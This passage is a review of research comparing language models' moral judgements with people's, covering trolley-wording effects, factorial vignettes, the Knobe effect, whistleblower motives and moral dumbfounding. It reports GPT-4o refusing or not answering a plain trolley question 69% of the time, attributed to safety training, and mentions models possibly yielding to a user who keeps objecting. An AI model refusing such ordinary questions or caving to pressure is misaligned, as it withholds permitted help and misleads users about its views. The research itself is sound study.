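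The results looked much better when the researchers pooled each model's choices across severities and orders. Four of the five models then had a coherent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much like most people's. For at least three of the four, this ranking matched none that the model had produced in a single set. Averaging is the standard remedy for an order effect, and it may have removed irrelevant variation here, but it can also produce a coherent set of values that the model never used on any occasion. Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral judgements also change with order and wording, and that it is not settled whether models' judgements change more.

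### The trolley question asked four ways

Trolley cases allow a more direct check, because the human pattern is well known. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, a model built to reason before it answers, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to choose whatever does the most good overall. Johannes Himmelreich reran the experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* with four OpenAI models, including two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini.

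The original prompt included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and allowed the answers "Yes or No". Besides the version that describes the case instead of naming it, Himmelreich wrote one with the answers reversed to "No or Yes" and one with the question changed to whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each cell below gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the switch case, then for the footbridge case.

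| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 7 | 88 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 2 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
| o3 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 6 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time on the original trolley prompt. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that makes the model less likely to give advice. When he instead described the case or asked whether turning the trolley was permissible, GPT-4o almost always approved. Counting the non-answers as moral opposition made GPT-4o look opposed to turning the trolley, and produced the apparent difference between reasoning models and others on the switch case.

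The contrast between the two cases held up better than the individual percentages. Every model approved of the switch more often than the push in all four wordings, but the size of the gap was much less stable. With the cases described, o3-mini's approval fell by 29 points, close to the 30-point fall that Awad and colleagues found in people, while GPT-4o's fell from 100% to 0%. Each model's percentage comes from repeated runs of that one model, though, so 71% approval isn't very like a country in which 71% of people approve and the rest disagree.

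GPT-4o-mini rarely or never advised pushing the man, yet it called the push permissible 92% of the time. These answers could reflect a coherent view, because an act can be permissible without being advisable, so the rewording may have changed the question. But a coherent view is less likely given that, in the switch case, the model still answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

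GPT-4o's answers to the same wording also changed between sessions. It said yes to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version was supposedly identical. Its answers had been stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other surrounding software. A researcher who ran a prompt many times in one afternoon would miss this variation, and a researcher who tested a different wording in each session could easily mistake it for a framing effect.

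### Whether models shift where people do

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared the shifts themselves. They started with dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as by killing a gang leader to free hostages. They then wrote versions that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding. To limit the effects of format, they asked each question in three forms and two orders, ten times each.

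The rewordings usually made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break the rule. People shifted by similar amounts. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, willingness rose by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, by 10.5 when the suffering was vivid, and by 8.3 when the text spelled out the benefit. Most models showed the reverse pattern, responding most to the stated benefit, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the exceptions.

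Only some of these changes are rewordings. Many people think they owe more to their own families than to strangers, so changing who the hostages are changes a moral fact. The effect of vivid language is closer to pure framing, though readers may also learn from a mention of terrified screams that the victims are suffering more than they had assumed.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its judgments shifted as theirs did when the dilemmas were reworded. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals. OpenHermes, a 7-billion-parameter model, agreed on 35%, but its shifts matched people's more closely across dilemmas when the rewording made the suffering vivid or spelled out the benefit. For vivid suffering, its shifts correlated with people's at .61, compared with .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

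These figures are rough. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about .45 could easily be due to chance, and most of the correlations reported for each developer's best model were lower. Each dilemma had up to four versions and each person saw only one, so only about 33 people can have judged each version. A percentage from 33 people can easily be off by 10 points or more, which is as large as the shifts being measured. Even a perfectly human-like model would correlate imperfectly with data this noisy. The design is still the right one, and a survey of several thousand people could show whether the models' different pattern is real.

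Loaded language can have a stronger effect than vivid description. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should receive treatment and were then given information about a patient's wealth, race or caring duties in either neutral or moralised words. With the moralised wording, GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time. For GPT-5.2, moralised wording roughly doubled the effect of information about wealth on its choices but made almost no difference to the effect of caring duties. A moralised description may also hint at the answer the questioner wants, and both people and chatbots can respond to such hints.

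The trolley and footbridge cases differ in a fact, whether the bystander pushes somebody, although this literature sometimes treats the difference as one of framing. Garcia and colleagues, for instance, report that two older OpenAI models reproduced people's greater reluctance to cause harm in person, and call this a moral framing effect. A model's response to that fact is better evidence of a human-like sensitivity than a response to the wording would be, because the fact matters to people.

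### Stability as a test of moral skill

Some researchers prefer to test models without comparing them to humans. In their 2026 follow-up, Kilov and colleagues had models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases with and without distractions. The study is based on an explicit proposal to measure moral sensitivity as invariance, meaning that a competent respondent should find the same features before and after a change that makes no moral difference. A tester can check this without deciding which features are correct, so the method needs neither human ratings nor another model as judge.

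Under the proposal, changes to a case must leave its moral structure alone and be distracting enough that a less capable respondent might fail. Without the second condition, a perfect score would mean very little, so the researchers borrowed two of their distractions from earlier experiments that had reported effects on models. They also assume, based on earlier comparisons with people, that the models do well on the cases without distractions, so the method still depends partly on human comparison.

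Invariance is a sensible standard for an adviser, who shouldn't give different advice because a user mentions the weather. It can't measure likeness to people, because irrelevant details change people's verdicts too. The result also depends on which changes a tester tries. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained further on moral argumentation. Reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of difficult cases before this training and in 6.6% afterwards. The researchers also described conflicts to the model from each side in turn. It took the narrator's side both times in 45.3% of conflicts before the training and in 44.0% afterwards. A tester who had only swapped the options would have seen a marked improvement and missed that the model still sided with both narrators almost as often as before.

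Comparing models with people is also difficult because people may use language models to answer surveys. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which as many as 45% of submissions to an online survey were written with the help of language models. Such answers would make people's framing effects look more like the models', and a researcher could then mistake a pattern in chatbot output for a human intuition.

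## Experiments that vary one moral feature at a time

The switch and footbridge cases differ in more than one morally relevant way, which is why Awad and colleagues added the loop case. Factorial vignettes are a more general way to separate features. Psychologists write a version of a story for every combination of a few features and compare the verdicts. This measures a sensitivity profile directly, because it gives the direction and size of each feature's effect.

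### How to compute a component effect

Suppose again that smoke is seeping into a hospital ward and will kill five patients, but that a porter can now save them by pressing a button. In the side-effect versions, the button diverts the smoke into another room, where a sixth patient suffocates. In the means versions, it tips the sixth patient out of bed onto the vent, and the patient's body blocks it. The death is avoidable if the sixth patient would otherwise live, and unavoidable if the smoke would kill this patient whatever the porter did. The porter presses a button in all four versions so that personal force stays the same. The table gives imaginary ratings, from 1 to 7, of how permissible it is to press the button.

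| Version | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, unavoidable | 6 | 6 |
| Side effect, avoidable | 4 | 2 |
| Means, unavoidable | 3 | 5 |
| Means, avoidable | 1 | 1 |

The model's ratings look fairly human on the usual measures. They average 3.5, the same as people's, and the two sets correlate at .74.

A component effect is the average rating when a feature is present minus the average when it is absent, with the other features balanced. For people, the effect of making the death a means is (3 + 1)/2 − (6 + 4)/2 = −3, and the effect of making it avoidable is (4 + 1)/2 − (6 + 3)/2 = −2. For the model, the corresponding effects are −1 and −4. Making the death a means therefore lowers people's ratings more than making it avoidable does, while the reverse is true for the model.

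The balance is essential because a researcher who tested only the first and last versions would see both ratings fall from 6 to 1 and conclude that people and the model judge alike.

Component effects don't show how features combine. A second model that rated the four versions 7, 3, 2 and 2 would have the same component effects as people, −3 and −2. But making the death avoidable would lower this model's rating by 4 points when the death is a side effect and wouldn't change it when the death is a means. For people in the example, it lowers the rating by 2 points either way. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another. A model with a human sensitivity profile should match people's interactions as well as their component effects.

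### Stories from published experiments

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, computed component effects for language models using stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The question was what caused an event in 144 of the stories, and whether an act was morally permissible in 62. Two experts marked the features of each story, and 25 people answered its question yes or no. The moral features included whether the harm was a means, whether it was avoidable, whether the act involved personal force and whether the act also benefited the person acting.

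The researchers first measured overall agreement. They classed people's answer to each story as "ambiguous" if between 40% and 60% said yes, and otherwise as "yes" or "no", then checked how often each model's answer fell in the same class. On the moral stories, agreement rose from 27% for GPT-2 to 42% for GPT-4, although one version of GPT-3.5 scored only 20%. The researchers warn against comparing chatbots directly with older models, because they had to measure the older models' answers differently. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, more than GPT-4, because people's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 stories.

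The effects of individual features were more informative. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less accepting of harm that involved personal force. These two and an early version of Claude were much more accepting than the other models of harm that would have happened anyway. People were also more accepting of acts that benefited the person acting, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to be less accepting of them. GPT-4 therefore partly resembled the first imaginary model, because its verdicts depended on whether the harm was avoidable but did not clearly depend on whether it was a means or a side effect.

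Misreading the stories doesn't seem to explain these differences. Nie and colleagues asked each of four models to explain ten of its moral answers that differed from people's. A small model got the facts of the story wrong in three of its explanations, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 got them right every time.

One weakness of the study is that its 62 stories were not written as a single balanced set. If the stories in which harm was a means also tended to involve personal force, the effects of the two features would be hard to separate. People and models judged the same stories, so any imbalance can't by itself create a difference between them, but it could lead researchers to attribute a difference to the wrong feature.

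Sauter and Schirmer avoided this problem by comparing each dilemma with altered versions of itself. How much a model's answers shifted didn't depend on how strictly it followed moral rules in the original dilemmas. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones. But the researchers changed only one feature at a time, so they couldn't measure interactions between features.

### Dilemmas built from a template

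Models may also have read published stories during training. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write new ones from a causal template, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The harm was either a means, where the act causes the harm and the harm brings about the good outcome, or a side effect, where the act causes both separately. The template also set whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the main character acted or failed to stop somebody else. These three features gave eight versions of each of 50 scenarios, or 400 items.

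In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, but residents will be disappointed to lose the use of it for a while. In the unavoidable version, the city has ordered construction there anyway.

One hundred people judged ten of the scenarios. They rated an act less permissible when the harm was a means to an end (estimated effect −0.09) and when it was avoidable (−0.24). The researchers had also expected people to judge acting more harshly than failing to prevent harm. The study reports no credible effect, although the estimate shows a small one in the opposite direction. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also gave lower ratings when the harm was a means or avoidable, and neither clearly distinguished acting from failing to prevent harm.

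This result is more favourable to the models than the one from *MoCa*, but the test was weak. Matching the direction of an effect is easier than matching its size, and even the first imaginary model gets both directions right. The human effects were also very small. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not, which would weaken the contrast between avoidable and unavoidable harm.

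The stories may also have blurred the contrast between means and side effect. The text says that the renovation requires closing the park "as a means to" improving it, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park, whereas in the footbridge case the man's body stops the trolley. A respondent could therefore react to the word "means" even though the harm hardly serves as one. GPT-4 also couldn't reliably keep the two structures apart when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately.

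### Why models' effects look larger than people's

A model can also respond to the right feature too strongly. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, usually collecting 100 responses from each model. The models often showed the same effects as people, but more strongly.

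One of the experiments tested the effect of hindsight. People judge a risky act more harshly when it happens to end badly, and the largest standardised effect of the outcome on their judgements was 0.83. The effects for GPT-4, Claude and Llama ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini gave few valid answers.

These figures don't show that the outcome changed the models' ratings several times as much as people's. A standardised effect is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, and repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from many people. In another of the experiments, the standard deviation of blame ratings for a harmful act was 1.32 for people and 0.30 on average for the models. A one-point difference there would give a standardised effect of about 0.8 for people and 3.3 for a model. Comparing component effects in points on the rating scale avoids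 this distortion.

Another difference between the models and people is harder to attribute to low variation. When people see the good and bad outcomes side by side, the outcome has much less effect on most of their judgements. Neither model quite matched this pattern. When the models saw both outcomes, the outcome no longer affected GPT-4's judgements of probability, recklessness and negligence, while most of its effects on Llama's judgements grew.

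In an experiment on rules, participants read about someone who might have broken a rule and judged whether that person had broken it. The rule's purpose was morally good in some versions and bad in others, and the person defeated that purpose in only some of them. Defeating a good purpose raised people's ratings of rule-breaking by about two points, while defeating a bad purpose made no significant difference. All four models reproduced this interaction, and GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at .92.

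GPT-4 may still have produced the pattern through a different process. People's judgments of whether the person had done something bad statistically accounted for the interaction in their answers, but GPT-4's judgments did not account for the interaction in its answers. Almeida and colleagues take this as some evidence of a different process, but the evidence is fairly indirect, because a model's separate rating of badness may be a poor measure of whatever affects its other answers.

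### Whether models combine features as people do

The largest replication suggests that models reproduce interactions less often than individual effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects, which are component effects when the design is balanced, and 46 to 63% of interactions. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, these percentages come from nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 of interactions.

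*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a wider gap in experiments on the effects of media. A model reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of the 22 interactions.

Interactions are also harder to replicate than main effects in studies of people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and in a balanced design with two features, its estimate is twice as uncertain as that of a main effect from the same participants. Published interactions are therefore more likely to be flukes, and a model that answered exactly as people do would not reproduce those. So flukes in the original studies may be part of the reason models reproduce interactions less well than main effects.

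Other results suggest that the models' success rates overstate their similarity to people. When the original experiment had found no significant effect in people, the models produced one 68 to 83% of the time. Li, one of the researchers, attributes this to how little a model's answers vary, which makes even small differences statistically significant. A model that produced a significant effect three-quarters of the time, but in a random direction, would match people's effects about 38% of the time without sharing any of their sensitivities. The models did much better than this on main effects, but their lowest rate for interactions, 46%, was not much higher.

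Most of the 156 experiments were not about morality, and the models did worse on topics such as race, gender and ethics. Tsinghua University reports that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. The models' success rates on moral experiments are therefore probably lower than their overall rates. The overall rates provide little evidence that models combine moral features as people do, though they don't show that models fail to.

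These experiments may be less informative when repeated with future models, which may have been trained on similar results. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model whose training material included 63 experiments from the collection that Cui and colleagues released. A model trained to predict such results could reproduce people's component effects, and even their interactions, and still be only an opinion predictor.

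### The Knobe effect

Almeida and colleagues repeated several experiments, including one by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about harming the environment and only wants to make money. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. In 2003, 82% of the people who read this story said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said that he helped the environment intentionally.

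The Knobe effect is the tendency to call harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones. Knobe's first experiment involved 78 people in a Manhattan park. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which turns classic psychology experiments into tests for models, he found a similar difference with a second story about a lieutenant and his soldiers, where 77% of people called the harmful side effect intentional and 30% called the helpful one intentional.

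The effect is an unusually good test of a moral sensitivity because it appears in a question that doesn't seem to be about morality. The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, and few people would state a rule that harm is more intentional than help. A model is therefore unlikely to get the human answer by applying a familiar moral norm. But it could have learned the answer from the many papers about the chairman. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always called the harm intentional and never the help, which would be unsurprising if they recognised the story.

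*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used 80 less famous scenarios from earlier research on people, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The researchers asked base and tuned models from three families to rate, from 0 to 10, how intentional each side effect was, and repeated the whole set 283 times.

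| Model | Base: harmful, helpful | Base gap | Tuned: harmful, helpful | Tuned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios had a gap of 3.15. Tuned Gemma's gap was fairly close to this, and the other two tuned models' gaps were about half as large. Two smaller models and a larger version of Gemma had gaps ranging from −0.09 to 0.39 before tuning and from 1.70 to 6.07 afterwards.

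The researchers then tried to remove the effect from the tuned models with a technique called patching. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a set of numbers called activations to the next. The researchers ran the same scenario through the base and tuned models, replaced the tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and let the tuned model finish. Patching at the most effective layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the models learned the effect during tuning.

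### Whether tuning created the effect

The base models' small gaps, like the lack of bias in Cheung and colleagues' base model, might instead arise because base models don't treat a request for a rating as something to answer. The prompt described the scale in a sentence and gave no examples of completed ratings. A base model that had the same disposition as people but couldn't use the scale would appear to lack that disposition.

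The base models' answers look partly random. Whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 3.16, so averages of 40 of them have a standard deviation of 3.16/√40, or 0.50. The base models' averages over 40 scenarios varied by 0.59 to 0.62 between runs, more than averages of random numbers would. This variation doesn't prove that the models answered at random, because tuned Gemma's ratings of helpful side effects varied just as much and still showed a clear pattern. But it makes an average near the middle of the scale weak evidence of a considered judgement.

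At least two of the base models, Llama and Gemma, were not answering entirely at random. Their gaps were 0.24 and 0.51, and with 283 runs, random variation would rarely produce a gap larger than about 0.1. Gemma's gap could have arisen in at least two ways. The base model might have had a weak disposition that it always expressed. Or it might already have had the tuned version's full gap of 3.83, but given a meaningful rating only 13% of the time and otherwise produced numbers unrelated to the scenario. Its overall gap would then be 0.13 × 3.83, or about 0.5.

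The base models did about as well as the tuned models on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, although they scored lower on a test of truthfulness. But such tests usually involve choosing among listed answers, which a base model can do without being able to use a rating scale. A better check, which Raimondi and colleagues do not report, would be to ask for ratings of acts that were plainly deliberate or plainly accidental. If a base model rated both at about 5, we could learn very little from its ratings of the side effects.

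Patching doesn't settle the question either. Replacing all the activations at a layer discards everything the tuned model has computed up to that point, so the patched model is the base model's earlier layers followed by the tuned model's later ones. If the base model can't use the scale, the patched model may not be able to either, and then the gap will disappear whatever caused it.

Patching seems to have done more than remove one bias, since on a broad test of knowledge both patched models scored much closer to the base versions than to the tuned ones. Base Mistral scored 59.5%, tuned Mistral 53.4% and patched Mistral 59.3%. For Gemma, the figures were 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.7%.

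Sauter and Schirmer could strengthen or weaken a tuned Llama model's response to vivid suffering by adjusting its activations, but altering a response doesn't show when the model acquired it. The response could have come from the text the model was first trained on or from tuning.

Experiments that swap the tuning material are more relevant to the origin of the effect. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned some copies of two base models, OLMo and T5, on their usual examples and others on the other model's examples. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect. If tuning creates biases, models tuned on the same examples should have similar patterns of bias. But the patterns were more alike in models that shared a base model than in models that shared tuning examples. The same was true of tuned versions of Llama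 2 and Mistral.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate in the first stage of training and that tuning then makes them more visible. Their results make this a realistic possibility for the Knobe effect, since a bias can depend on the base model even when it is nearly invisible there. But they did not measure the Knobe effect, and the groups of similar models were not sharply separated. OLMo and T5 also differ in both design and training text, so the shared patterns may not come from the text alone.

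When asked for ratings, tuned models show the Knobe effect and base models barely do, but this doesn't establish that tuning created the underlying disposition.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by showing a base model several completed ratings of unrelated things, such as how heavy various objects are, before asking about Bill. They could also tune a base model only on ratings with no moral content. If the Knobe effect then appeared at full strength, it could hardly have come from the tuning examples, so the model must have acquired the disposition from its pretraining text. If the model used the scale well but still rated harmful and helpful side effects alike, Raimondi and colleagues' explanation would become much more likely.

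## Motives, reasons and choices that go with a verdict

As the Knobe effect illustrates, people's moral judgements also affect how they answer other questions. Someone who thinks the porter was wrong to block the vent with a patient's body will probably suspect him of callousness, look for a reason if asked for one, and hesitate to do the same. A model that judges as people do should show some of these responses too. A model that has only learned which verdict goes with which kind of story could get the verdict right but still answer differently from people about motives, reasons and what it would choose.

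### Why a colleague reports fraud

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared the motives that people and models attribute to the same act. In their story, a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for more services than patients received, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Bauer either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. Whistleblowing suits this comparison because people often have mixed feelings about it, and may admire Bauer's sense of duty while still suspecting a grudge.

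The human ratings came from two samples in an earlier study. In one, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, and in the other, 742 people read that they had heard about it some time afterwards. Each person read one version and used a six-point scale to rate Bauer's character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. For each human sample, Wu and Dreher collected 200 responses to each version from each of five models. They told the models to answer as a German member of the public of a given age and gender, and asked only for numbers.

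The table shows how much average ratings changed between the version in which Bauer stays silent and the three in which Bauer reports the fraud. The human figures are for the sample of 125.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +0.62 |
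| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.20 | +0.49 | +0.26 |

The models' character ratings seem fairly similar to people's. All five models rated Bauer's character higher for reporting the fraud, and most gave their highest ratings when Bauer told the hospital or the regulator, as people did. Across the four versions, the models' average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller human sample at .90 to .95. But a correlation over only four averages can be high even when the ratings differ from people's in important ways. Llama's was .92, although it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

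The models differed from people in the motives they attributed to Bauer. People rated the wish to help no higher when Bauer reported the fraud than when Bauer stayed silent, but every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People rated hostility higher when Bauer reported the fraud. Gemini came close to the human result, while three of the other models rated the whistleblower slightly less hostile than the silent colleague. Averaged over all versions, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

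Grizzard's team had found that models exaggerated differences that people also saw, which rescaling the ratings might partly correct. Rescaling cannot turn the models' rise here into the flat line that people produced. The human figure of −0.01 has a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.48, and even Llama's increase lies outside it. When people rated the wish to help, they may have been thinking of Dr Schmitt, whom staying silent protects. If the models instead rated the wish to help the patients and the insurer, part of the disagreement would be about whom Bauer was helping.

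Wu and Dreher also found that people who saw more hostility in Bauer tended to judge Bauer's character less favourably. After allowing for the other motives and the version of the story, the coefficient was between −0.13 and −0.15. In four of the five models, the link was significantly weaker, with coefficients between −0.07 and +0.01. The difference for Gemini narrowly missed significance. These effects are small even in people, and the models often gave the top rating to every item about duty, which can distort such coefficients. When the researchers reduced the models' samples to the size of the human one, the difference between GPT-4o and people was significant in only 59% of random draws.

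None of this shows how anybody reached a judgement. Respondents rated motives and character together, so people who disliked Bauer for some other reason may have attributed hostility to Bauer afterwards. Wu and Dreher are also cautious about comparing the two human samples. Respondents in the larger sample saw 0.34 points less duty in Bauer's conduct than those in the smaller one, while the models' ratings barely changed when they were given the corresponding story and ages. But the samples also differed in age and recruitment, so the difference need not come from hearing the news second-hand. The study covers only one scenario, and the cause of the models' charitable view of whistleblowers is unknown. It could be the training text, tuning or how the models use the scale.

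A further experiment could avoid the main causal problem by stating the motive in the story. In half the versions, Bauer would be competing with Schmitt for a promotion. Researchers could then compare how much the rivalry changes character ratings from models and from people, to test whether a hostile motive counts against a whistleblower as much for models as for people.

### Keeping a verdict without a reason

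Haidt's story of the brother and sister is the best-known example of moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral verdict after losing their reasons for it. If the verdict depended on the reasons, people would give it up when the reasons failed. Haidt thought they kept it because a quick feeling of revulsion had produced it.

The original evidence for this famous finding is slight. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) appeared in a university report series, not a peer-reviewed journal, and drew on interviews with about 30 American students. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the design. The students judged stories about incest, cannibalism and a man who steals to save his wife's life. The experimenter also invited them to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls. In the incest case, an interviewer argued against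 whatever reasons they gave for disapproving. The share who said the siblings' behaviour was OK rose from 20% to 32%, so about two-thirds still disapproved at the end.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people still had their reasons, because they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was 25. They then interviewed another 28 students in much the same way as the original study. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict. Fifteen appeared dumbfounded, agreeing at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. But all 21 still expected it to have bad consequences. Most of those asked about this inconsistency said they had felt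 pressed to answer as if no harm would follow.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left for their verdict. Only 14 of 53 students both accepted that the siblings came to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody gets hurt. Four of these 14 had still said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one changed her verdict and another changed her principle. A third said he had only been describing the prevailing norm and did not disapprove himself. That left one student of the 53 who kept the verdict without a reason. The third student had used "not OK" in Hare's inverted commas, as an opinion predictor would, and his survey answer had looked the same as a sincere one.

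Other psychologists replied that these rules excluded too many people. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) argues that endorsing a reason on a list is not sufficient, because the person may not have based the verdict on it. In interviews for *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), participants admitted having no reasons in 17% of responses and gave bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" in 9%.

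McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found dumbfounding outside the West as well. After reading counterarguments, participants could say that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Of 181 Indian participants, 49% said that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason for at least one of four stories. More gave this answer for the footbridge case (26%) than for the incest story (18%), although philosophers have spent decades proposing reasons not to push the man. The method may overcount dumbfounding, because participants who claimed to have a reason then had to type it. Even on these figures, most people who condemned an act thought they could say why, so having no reason is not a necessary sign of an intuition.

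The models tested by Zhu and Lazar could list many considerations, so a language model is unlikely to run out of things to say. A more useful test is whether it keeps its verdict after somebody has rebutted its reasons. If it does, the verdict may not have depended on those reasons, as Haidt's account of intuition would predict. But the memorising model would also keep its verdict, as would a model trained never to approve of incest. If the model changes its verdict, the verdict may have rested on the reasons it gave, or the model may just be agreeing with a user who keeps objecting.

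A tester could separate some of these possibilities by giving sound rebuttals in half the conversations and irrelevant ones in the other half. A model that gives in to both is probably just being agreeable. The tester should also ask the model whether harm will follow, since many of Royzman's students did not believe that the act would be harmless. The story should be new, because the model's training data probably includes the one about the siblings and discussion of people's failure to justify condemning them.

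*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* applies the dumbfounding method to GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5, using harmless acts that people strongly condemn. It examines both the models' judgements and their actions. All three are tuned models, so a refusal to approve of such an act or help with it could reflect a developer's rule about offensive requests.

### Reasons that do not fit the choice

A model can also give an impressive reason that has little to do with what it chose. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. They had another language model sort the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest two stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two to other people's expectations and to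 rules, and those at the highest two to abstract principles such as universal rights.

About 86% of the models' responses were at the two highest stages, compared with about 20% of people's. Only 10% were at stage 4, which is about keeping rules and accounts for roughly half of human responses. Some models also gave principled justifications for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But for most models, reasons and choices broadly agreed, with an overall association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

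Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism": tuning has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally comes first. They accept that their evidence can't prove this, and that the scoring may be partly circular, because tuning rewards language much like that of Kohlberg's highest stages. A more basic problem is that Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, and a respondent can defend either answer with reasoning from any stage. It is therefore unclear what makes a choice typical of stage 3, so the alleged mismatches are hard to interpret.

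Even a clear mismatch wouldn't be evidence that a model lacks an intuition, because on Haidt's account people also tend to find their reasons after reaching a verdict. The models' reasons differ from people's mainly because they appeal to high principle more often, and this difference may be weak evidence of how the models judge.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, asked models to decide whom a driverless car should save in 640 scenarios and to give their reasons either before or after choosing. In the half of the scenarios that involved a choice between groups of different sizes, the models saved the larger group 79% of the time when they reasoned first and 64% of the time when they chose first.

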